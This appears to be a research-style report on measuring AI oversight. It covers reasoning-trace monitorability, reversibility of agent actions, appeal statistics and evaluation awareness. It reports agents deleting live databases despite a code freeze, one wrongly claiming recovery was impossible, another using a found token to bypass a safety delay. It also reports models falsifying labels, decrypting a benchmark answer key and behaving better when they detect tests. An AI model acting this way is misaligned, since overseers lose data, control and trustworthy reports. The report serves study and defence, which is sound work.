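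Emmons and colleagues may still be right about harder cases. Monitors did almost perfectly in their experiments, and Bürger and colleagues think this is because the tasks forced the model to reason at length about what the monitor was looking for. A patient's sex, by contrast, can influence many small steps without the model needing a separate step to reason about it. So a plan to get round a portal's defences might show up in a trace more reliably than a slight bias against certain postcodes, although nobody has shown this for serious misconduct. Bürger and colleagues tested only harmless tasks, on models with at most 31 billion parameters.

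They acknowledge that the test penalises only omissions, so a model that claimed every detail of a case had influenced it would score perfectly. Small effects can also distort the score. Bürger and colleagues ignore cases in which the input changes the success rate by less than eight percentage points. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the same ratio but includes every question with a positive effect. If the effect is due to chance, R will be close to zero, and a few mentions will be enough to bring the score to 1.

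### Does the record predict the decision?

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* proposes a test for records that people keep on purpose, such as case notes. Each record has to include the condition that would have changed the decision. For the claimant with €10,400, a caseworker might write that payments would continue if her savings were below €10,200.

In the first part of the test, someone who had no role in the decision reads only the record and predicts what would happen if a fact changed. The reader might predict that payments would continue with savings of €9,000 and would still stop if she moved to another postcode. In the second part, the assessor gives the same version of the model the original case, once unchanged and once with the new fact, and withholds the record both times. The predictions are then either right or wrong:

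| | The decision changes | The decision stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The record implies a change** (savings of €9,000) | As predicted | The stated reason may be decoration |
| **The record implies no change** (new postcode) | Something unstated may have mattered | As predicted |

A wrong prediction is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the record was false. The model may be unstable, or the original decision may have relied on context that the rerun lacked. The assessor should repeat the runs with the same inputs to see how often the decision changes anyway. A correct prediction shows that the savings affected the decision, but not that the bank reported them correctly.

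The test can reveal a fabricated reason because whoever wrote the record doesn't know which facts the assessor will change. The reader has to predict the result before seeing it, so a vague record can't pass just because it is consistent with every result. If the record doesn't support any prediction, the assessor reports that separately.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* is a position paper, and the test it proposes is still untried. Its author, Jérémie Lumbroso, has more than a thousand records on which he could run it. He did audit ten statements in his own projects that were meant to specify what would reverse a decision. All ten instead described how hard the decision would be to reverse, which doesn't let a reader predict anything. An office running the test would also need the same version of the model that made the decision. If the supplier has withdrawn that version by the time a claimant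 appeals, nobody can run the second part of the test.

### Faithful or monitorable?

A reasoning trace is faithful if it gives the reasons that drove the decision. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect a particular behaviour. A trace can be monitorable without being faithful. For example, if a shoplifter says "I'm only looking" whenever he is about to steal, and at no other time, a guard who knows this can catch him every time, even though the statement is false. A trace could also be faithful without being monitorable, if it gave the model's real reasons in a shorthand that nobody else can read.

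Monitorability is easier to measure because it needs only a behaviour that researchers can check independently. In OpenAI's tests, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Some tests ask whether a hint affected the answer, as in the experiments on faithfulness. Others ask which steps the model took to solve a problem or whether its output has a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the metric plainly:

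monitorability = share of real cases the monitor flags × share of clean cases it clears

A monitor that flags 80% of violations and clears 90% of clean runs scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears no clean runs. One that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25, so a score has to be well above 0.25 to be good evidence that a monitor can tell violations from clean runs.

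A monitor can score well and still be hard to use. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs contain a violation. The monitor that scores 0.72 will catch eight of them and also flag 999 clean runs, so someone has to read about a thousand traces to find eight violations. The score doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common violations are.

In practice, a monitorability score depends on both the model that produces the trace and the monitor that reads it, though *Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the model alone. OpenAI found that some differences in monitorability between its models came from the monitor's errors, for example when a long trace confused it about whether the user had given approval before or after an action. A developer could therefore raise the score by using a better monitor, without changing the traces.

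### Does visibility fall as capability rises?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly deployed model at the time, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that did not push the models to evade monitoring, monitors that read only the reasoning traces did worse with Astra at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter traces, which often left out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrowed with longer traces but remained in two sets of tests, where the reasons in Astra's traces seemed unrelated to the input that had shifted its answers.

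Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the information it had used. Less reassuringly, in one test both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it hid them less well.

Two models from one company can't establish a trend, and they differ in training as well as capability. The monitor in these tests was also GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be better at interpreting text written in its own style. Even so, OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misconduct. It says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are well behaved.

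Visible reasoning will probably also decline as models improve, because they can do more without writing out the steps, much as a pupil who has learned long division later does it in her head. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more than earlier models when it wasn't allowed to reason in writing. For any fixed task, such as checking a benefits claim, written reasoning may therefore become less necessary with each new model, though it may remain necessary and informative on tasks at the edge of a model's ability. A fair comparison between models should report results for both kinds of task, since a test that always uses the same tasks will tend to show a decline in visible reasoning, and one that gets harder with every model may hide it.

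Logs of actions don't depend on a model's own account of what it did. An office can record every payment its model stops, however capable the model is, as long as the model can't act through channels the log doesn't cover. But reviewers often can't tell from actions alone whether the model made a deliberate choice or an honest mistake. If a model wrongly stops a claimant's payments, the log entry will look the same whether the model misread her bank statement or counted her postcode against her.

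## Can a wrong action or decision be undone?

When an official finds a wrongly stopped payment in the log, she still has to repair the damage. Whether she can do so depends on what the office saved, what she has permission to change, and what others have done since. Repairs are easiest to assess on computer systems, where a tester can compare the data before the agent's action with the data after the repair.

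### What exact restoration requires

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever makes the repair must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

If an AI agent at the benefits office overwrites a claimant's bank details, a caseworker may be able to restore the old ones from the database's version history. She could also find the old account number in a log of the change, but she couldn't restore it without permission to edit the record. If the office has already paid €900 into the wrong account, correcting the number won't recover the money.

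Compensation always leaves some difference from the earlier state, but the difference can be tiny. When Waghmare and Sufi created a certain kind of table in SQLite, a common database program, and then deleted it, an empty internal table remained. They count the deletion as compensation because the database is not exactly as it was. The difference can also be large, as when a shop refunds a mistaken charge that has already made the customer's rent payment bounce.

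### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort the tools that agents use into five classes according to what recovery would take:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Share of 536 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the tool changes nothing | Act | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved state | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or keep to an agreed budget | 3.4% |
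| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act alone | 21.5% |

The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Of the 203 tools that can change something, 115 (57%) are in the highest class, partly because the scheme cautiously classifies each tool by the broadest effect it can have, unless a specific rule covers a narrower use. A tool that sends messages to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the messages, because someone may already have read them.

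These percentages describe the tools in a catalogue, not how often agents use them, and the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His rating matched the draft label for 75 (51%), was higher for 67 and lower for 6. The review is not an independent check, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved ratings that an AI had proposed for 139 of the tools. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, so the 51% match rate can't be applied to the whole catalogue.

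Sufi put only two tools in R1, although the sample included all 31 tools with a draft label of R1. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who would carry out the recovery. Two careful assessors could give the same tool different classes because they imagine different offices using it. An assessor should name the office, the person making the repair and the backup before assigning a class.

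Waghmare and Sufi also ran 738 checks of their classification software, and it gave the expected class every time. But they derived the expected classes from the same rules the software applies, so the result shows only that the software follows those rules.

They then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when the software would have paused for human approval. In 29 runs, planted instructions had misled the agent, and they could link the successful attack to a particular action. The software would have paused before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. It caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule. Because these were recordings, nobody answered the requests, so the results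 don't show whether a busy reviewer would have refused the right ones.

### The reversibility ratio

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four similar classes. An action may change nothing, be exactly reversible, be compensable or be irreversible. They summarise the tools available for a task in one number:

reversibility ratio = tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible / all available tools

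An agent planning a company dinner might have six tools that only look things up, two that edit a private draft, one that books a restaurant and one that pays a deposit. If the booking is compensable and the deposit irreversible, only the lookup and draft tools count, so the ratio is 8/10, or 0.8. Counting R0 and R1 tools in the same way would give a ratio of 0.68 for the 536 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's catalogue.

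Zhai and colleagues consider users who change their minds while an agent is working. If a user decides on an outdoor barbecue instead of a restaurant meal, the agent can discard its notes on restaurants without loss, but it can't recover a non-refundable deposit. They argue that such losses come from the available actions and not from the agent's skill, since even a much better planner can't unsend an email.

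However, an engineer can improve the ratio without changing the model, for instance by adding a cancellation period to the payment tool. The amount of irreversible damage, by contrast, depends on what the agent does. A more capable agent might detect the wrong date before it pays the deposit.

The ratio also doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. Zhai and colleagues claim that a run of n actions by an agent with a ratio ρ should be expected to include at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs. That doesn't follow unless the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with one tool for reading and one for paying has a ratio of 0.5. If it reads 99 files and makes one payment, the formula gives at least 50 such actions, but the agent has taken one. Weighting each tool by its use would fix this, although the ratio would then depend on the agent's behaviour as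 well as its tools.

Zhai and colleagues tested their approach in 1,008 runs with simulated tools. When a user changed the request, one method undid the agent's work only from the first conflicting action onwards, and another undid everything and started again. An AI judge rated the quality of the results nearly the same, at 3.07 out of 5 for the selective method and 3.17 for the full restart. The selective method discarded an average of 0.78 steps per run, compared with 11.41 for the full restart. Because the tools were simulated, the experiment doesn't show whether real cancellations would have worked.

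Reversibility can also be a matter of degree. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, earlier researchers trained agents to predict whether they could return to their starting state, or penalised them for making other states unreachable. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action by a language-model agent from 0 to 1 for reversibility, using rules that a person has written for each tool. A sequence gets the score of its least reversible step, so reversible steps can't make up for an irreversible one.

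Kang and colleagues blocked any action that changed data if they found no way to undo it or if its score was below 0.80. This rule raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of work. Stronger agents often did worse under it. On retail tasks, for example, one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Some tasks require an action that is hard to reverse, and the rule can block that action even when the agent would have used it correctly. The task scores don't measure how much harm the rule prevented, so we can't tell from them whether the loss was worthwhile.

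### Repairs that erase other people's work

A successful repair has to remove the mistake and keep whatever people have legitimately done since. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, sometimes added a later edit by someone else, and tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. They repeated each combination with four versions of the file, and all four gave the same result:

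| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved file | Restore it only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Left for a person to resolve | Only the agent's edit removed |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | Left for a person to resolve | Left for a person to resolve |

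A test that compared only the final file with the original would have given the first method full marks in every trial, including the eight in which it destroyed a colleague's work.

The same thing happened with databases. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo this also erased the row, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. In Git, which stores successive versions of software, the usual command for going back one step removed a colleague's later version from the history and left the agent's mistaken one in place.

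Even an action as simple as closing a browser tab can be fully undone only under some conditions. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, an unsaved draft in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. Assigning "close tab" a single reversibility class would therefore be wrong for some users.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these small, artificial tests to examine particular claims, so the tests can't show how often restoration fails in practice. None of the later edits happened during the repair, which would be harder to handle. But one failure is enough to refute a claim that a command always undoes an action. For example, if an agent at a benefits office wrongly changes 200 records on Monday and the office restores Monday morning's database on Thursday, it will also erase three days of correct changes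 to everyone else's records.

When an agent keeps notes between sessions, a mistake can survive in them after someone has corrected the original record. A caseworker might correct a claimant's savings from €10,400 to €1,040 while the agent keeps a note that she is over the limit. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory or other records and found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving this information than on recovering from errors in it.

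### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community founded by Jason Lemkin, who had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

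The deletion was restorable because an earlier version existed and Lemkin had the authority to bring it back, but he nearly didn't try. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may be why its answer was wrong. If Lemkin had believed it, the loss would have been permanent in practice. A test of reversibility should therefore check that a recovery procedure exists and that the people responsible can find and use it.

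Replit has since separated the databases developers use for testing from those that hold live data. Its user guide, *Data recovery*, explains that anyone with permission to edit a live database can return it to any second within a set period, seven days by default. Customers can shorten this period to six hours or switch the feature off, so whether a deletion can be undone might depend on the customer's settings. Restoring also replaces the current data, and users can't then move forward to a later point, so picking the wrong time may make things worse.

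In a second case, in April 2026, undoing the action depended on someone else's help. A coding agent running in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the deletion took about nine seconds. The database was on servers belonging to Railway, a hosting company. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent the deletion command directly to Railway's programming interface. Someone who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent this way took effect immediately.

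The backups also appeared to be gone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, but later restored it, apparently in full. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, this deletion was R3, hard to recover, because PocketOS couldn't reverse it without Railway's staff. Lemkin and PocketOS both got their data back, but only Lemkin could restore it himself. PocketOS also had about 30 hours of disruption, which recovering the data couldn't undo.

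Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent through its programming interface. If the same model sent the same command today, its owner would have two days to cancel it. Reversibility changed while reasoning capability stayed the same, which is good evidence that the two can be measured separately. An assessor also has to test every route to an action, since checking only Railway's website would have missed the danger.

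### How often do agents act irreversibly?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by agents that the company's customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

The 0.8% figure can't be compared directly with the 21.5% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi class as irreversible. An agent may read hundreds of files for every email it sends, so irreversible tools can be common in a catalogue but rarely used. The two studies also use different definitions.

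A small share of calls can still affect many tasks. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ = 0.33

The real figure is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to be concentrated in certain tasks, such as answering customers. Anthropic couldn't calculate that figure for these agents because it could examine only single calls, not whole tasks.

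The study has other limits. Anthropic's own model, Claude, labelled the calls, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the data by hand. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where work is often easy to restore from an earlier version. Some of the actions may have been simulated. Irreversible actions can also be correct, as most emails to customers probably are, so to estimate the danger, researchers would also need to know how many of the irreversible actions were wrong.

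### Decisions about people

An office can change "payments stopped" back to "payments active" in a second, but that won't undo an eviction. Four measures cover different parts of the repair:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Appeal rate | Appeals as a share of decisions against people |
| Overturn rate | Successful appeals as a share of all appeals |
| Time to remedy | Time from the wrong decision until the person has what she was owed |
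| Harm left after correction | Losses that remain once the office has put the decision right |

Offices can usually report appeal and overturn rates from their existing files. To measure time to remedy, they also need the date the money arrived, which may be weeks after the appeal succeeded. As with detection times, they have to count the cases still open. Harm left after correction is the hardest to measure, because someone has to contact people afterwards and ask what happened.

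A claimant who wrongly loses €900 a month in benefits for three months might pay €80 in interest on a loan and €40 in late fees. If the benefits office then pays her €2,700 in arrears, it restores the benefits but leaves her €120 worse off. If she also skipped meals or moved her children to another school, the payment doesn't undo that harm either.

### Why overturn rates mislead

Suppose that an office refuses 1,000 applications, 100 people appeal, and 80 of them win. It would be easy to conclude that 80% of the refusals were wrong. But people who appeal are not a random sample, and nobody has checked the other 900 refusals. If those were all correct, the office made 80 mistakes, an error rate of 8%. If they were all wrong, it made 980, an error rate of 98%. In general, with an appeal rate a and an overturn rate o,

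ao ≤ error rate ≤ ao + (1 − a)

This assumes that the appeal body is always right and that a successful appeal means the first decision was wrong. The applicant may instead have won by sending a document the office had never seen.

The office can narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If it checks 100 of the 900 and finds five mistakes, it can estimate that about 45 of the 900 were wrong. Adding the 80 successful appeals gives about 125 mistakes, or 12.5% of all refusals. The 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 18%, which narrows the range from 90 percentage points to about eight.

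With this estimate, the office can also calculate the share of its mistakes that appeals correct, which is 80 of 125, or 64%. This correction rate reflects reversibility more closely than the overturn rate does, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the office simplifies its appeal form, and 300 people appeal instead of 100, of whom 115 win. The overturn rate falls from 80% to 38%, while the correction rate rises from 64% to 92%. A manager trying to raise the overturn rate might make appeals so difficult that only people with overwhelming cases appealed.

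### Refusals in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance is a current, large-scale example. More than half of the people eligible for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, have a private Medicare Advantage plan. The insurers require advance approval for some treatments. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed the decisions that insurers reported to the federal government and found that they wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, or 6.4% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

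By the formula above, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%, but a review of individual refusals suggests it is much closer to 10%. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 refusals, chosen at random from those issued by 15 of the largest insurers during one week in June 2019. The reviewers found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The review predates the 2023 figures and may have used a different standard from the appeals. Even at 13%, 3.2 million refusals a year would include over 400,000 wrong ones.

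The official figures don't separate decisions that used software from those that didn't, so they can't be used to count how many of these refusals involved AI. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the largest of the insurers, refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating parts of its review process during that period. The timing is a reason to investigate the software, but it doesn't prove that the software caused the increase.

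In a 2023 lawsuit, patients' families alleged that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care and that the algorithm had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The families based the 90% figure on the share of refusals that patients overturned on appeal, but the complaint also said that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Together, these figures are consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%. Estimating the actual rate would require a random sample of cases in which staff used the tool, including those that nobody appealed.

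Winning an appeal may not repair the harm from a wrong denial. An insurer normally has up to 30 days to decide an appeal about treatment the patient hasn't received yet, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. If a patient leaves a nursing home because her insurer has stopped paying, and she wins her appeal three weeks later, the insurer can pay for further care, but she has still missed three weeks of rehabilitation when she most needed it.

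### Robodebt

Appeals correct decisions one at a time, which isn't enough when the rule behind them is wrong. Australia learned this from Robodebt, a scheme run from 2015 to 2019 by the department that is now Services Australia. Robodebt used a fixed calculation, not machine learning. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits.

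That calculation could create a debt where none existed. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If she had correctly reported no income while she was out of work, the system treated her as having failed to report A$1,000 a fortnight. The department then expected her to disprove the debt, often with payslips from several years earlier.

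In 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Some people did appeal and win. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department didn't challenge these rulings in a higher court, where a judgment would have become public and affected other cases. A table of overturn rates would have counted Carney's cases as successful corrections, even though the department kept using averaged income to raise debts until November 2019.

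In July 2020, about four years after some people had paid, the government began refunding the money it had collected. A class action added A$112 million in compensation, and the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. Neither the refunds nor the compensation could reverse the most serious harm. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the department claimed debts from them.

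To detect this kind of failure, an assessor can measure how long an office takes to stop using a faulty rule after a successful appeal exposes it, and what share of the other people affected have their cases reopened without having to ask. The benefits office whose software applied an expired savings limit could pass an ordinary appeals audit by repaying everyone who complained. But it would fail on these measures until it had corrected the limit and searched its records for everyone else whose payments the software had wrongly stopped.

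## How far do test results hold once a system is in use?

The benefits office's software applied a savings limit that had expired on 31 March. The same version would have passed a test on 30 March. A good test result may stop holding because something changes afterwards, as the limit did here. A test may also miss a failure because the failure is rare, or because the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

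### What a clean test proves

Suppose an office runs its agent on 300 test cases and the agent never acts without authority. If the agent breaks its limits with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1%, the office would see 300 clean runs only 4.9% of the time, and with a higher rate even less often. It can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. To get the general rule, set the chance to 5% and solve for p:

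(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so an office that sees one failure in 300 runs can claim only that its failure rate is below 1.6%. If it then fixes the fault, it can't simply count the other 299 runs as evidence for the repaired version, because the repair may have broken something else.

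Small tests can easily miss rare misconduct. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task, and OpenAI reports that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo had run GPT-5.6 Sol on the task only 100 times, which was enough to detect the problem because Sol falsified labels in 36 of those runs. At Astra's rate, a 100-run test would have an 84% chance of finding no falsification.

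### Why the bound is often too optimistic

The 3/n rule assumes independent runs. If the office's 300 runs are really 30 cases with ten runs each, the agent may fail or succeed on a case every time. Survey statisticians use a standard correction:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per case and ρ the correlation between runs of the same case. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the office can claim only a rate below about 5.5%. With ρ at 1, they are worth 30, and the limit is 10%. Repeating a case tells the office how consistent the agent is, but little about cases it hasn't tried.

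Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what testing could establish about software whose failure might kill people, such as an airliner's flight controls. Regulators want such failures to be rarer than about one in a billion hours. If the only evidence about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, a simple Bayesian calculation gives it only about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. To support the one-in-a-billion figure by testing alone, engineers would need on the order of a billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 100,000 years on one machine.

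Even this calculation holds only if conditions stay the same. If claimants start sending photographs of documents instead of typed forms, the 300 clean runs on typed forms provide little evidence of how the system will handle the new cases.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Counting failures treats all clean runs alike, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) distinguish between them by measuring each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model answers it in a specified harmful way, such as by explaining how to make chlorine gas. A request that the model refused may still have had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the instructions.

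Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, so every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies this logarithm by the same factor. In an invented example:

| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
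| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third at each step, from 6 to 4 to 2.7 to 1.8. A tester who stopped at 1,000 requests would probably have seen no harmful answer, but the forecast gives good reason to expect one by 100,000.

Jones and colleagues fit the line through the ten highest scores in the test. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across their tests of the riskiest request, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The method also assumes that requests in use resemble those in the test, but people trying to get around a safeguard have good reason to send different ones. It is harder to apply to an agent, whose misconduct may take many steps and many forms.

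Testers can also concentrate on the cases most likely to go wrong, an engineering method called accelerated testing that Pan and colleagues recommend. Suppose that 2% of claims contain contradictory documents and an agent fails on 3 of 300 such claims. Claims of this kind would then account for about 200 failures per million claims overall. The office would have had to test about 15,000 randomly chosen claims to include 300 of this kind. The calculation requires a good estimate of the 2%, and it can't include kinds of claim that nobody thought of.

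### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, threatens tests of conduct more than tests of ability. A model can pass a conduct test by behaving well until the test ends, but to pass most ability tests it has to do the task. Similarly, some learner drivers keep to the speed limit during their driving test and speed on the way home, but knowing that an examiner is watching doesn't make them any better at parking. Unless a model deliberately underperforms, awareness usually changes its ability score very little.

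*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a report on Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at 1,266 difficult web-search problems. In two cases, after an ordinary search failed, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It made 16 other attempts to do so.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that finite tests can't establish how a language model will behave outside them. If a test differs detectably from ordinary use, even in the structure of its prompts, a model that behaves well only when it detects the difference can produce the same results as one that always behaves well. Running more tests with the same detectable differences won't distinguish the two.

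### How common is it?

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of cases in which a model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Heidari and colleagues note that the experiments found a large increase after training aimed only at capability. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

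The rate varies considerably from test to test. The figures below come from the blog post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*; *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026); and OpenAI.

| Model | Test | Runs that mention being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Behavioural audits | 10% to 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI's research scenarios, with reasoning | 36.3% |
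| Claude Opus 4.5, preview | AISI's research scenarios, with reasoning | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, second-highest reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, second-highest reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, highest reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replay of OpenAI's own coding tasks | 9.6% |

Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra, but concluded that they were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model was so often aware that it was being tested and the evaluation was so short.

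How researchers score the text can matter even more than which test they choose. Heidari and colleagues had a language model rate other models' answers for awareness. On a scale from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower category when in doubt, it scored about 3% to 6% of the answers from the fully or partly trained Olmo models above zero. When it rated the same answers from 0 to 100, it scored 57% to 67% of them above zero. A developer could therefore report a tenfold difference in awareness without any change in the model. Measures also conflict within a single system card. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that the model scored higher for awareness than recent models on one of Anthropic's measures and lower on another.

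A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In each of six models, Heidari and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test prompts from real users' requests, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the strength of this pattern hardly predicted which prompts a model would comment on. Test prompts also differ from users' requests in topic, style and length, so the pattern may partly reflect those differences. Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so its true rate of test awareness may be higher than the measured rate.

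### Does awareness change conduct?

The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied whether models' own values biased their answers, and repeated its main experiment with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost every model. This shows that models can change their behaviour when they know they are being tested. It also suggests that most of them had not already been acting on a hidden suspicion of a test, because the note would have made little difference if they had.

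Researchers can suppress the internal activity associated with a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in use than in tests. But wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this when a real criminal made the request. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar suppression result for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

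Other results conflict. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which saying that they were being tested had little effect on how open reasoning models behaved, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse harmful requests more often. In the work by Apollo and OpenAI, reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly. The kind of test a model suspects also seems to matter. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote in its trace that the user was testing its ability than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. An average over both kinds of suspicion could show no effect even if each kind had a large one.

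The effect of recognizing a test differs between models and tests, so evaluators have to measure it each time. They can run the same cases with and without a note announcing the test. If misconduct falls from 4% to 1% with the note, the model behaves differently when it takes a case to be a test. The 4% may then underestimate misconduct in real use, because the model may also have taken some cases without the note to be tests. Dropping the runs in which its output mentions a possible test is a weaker remedy, since the most tempting cases may look most like tests and so be dropped.

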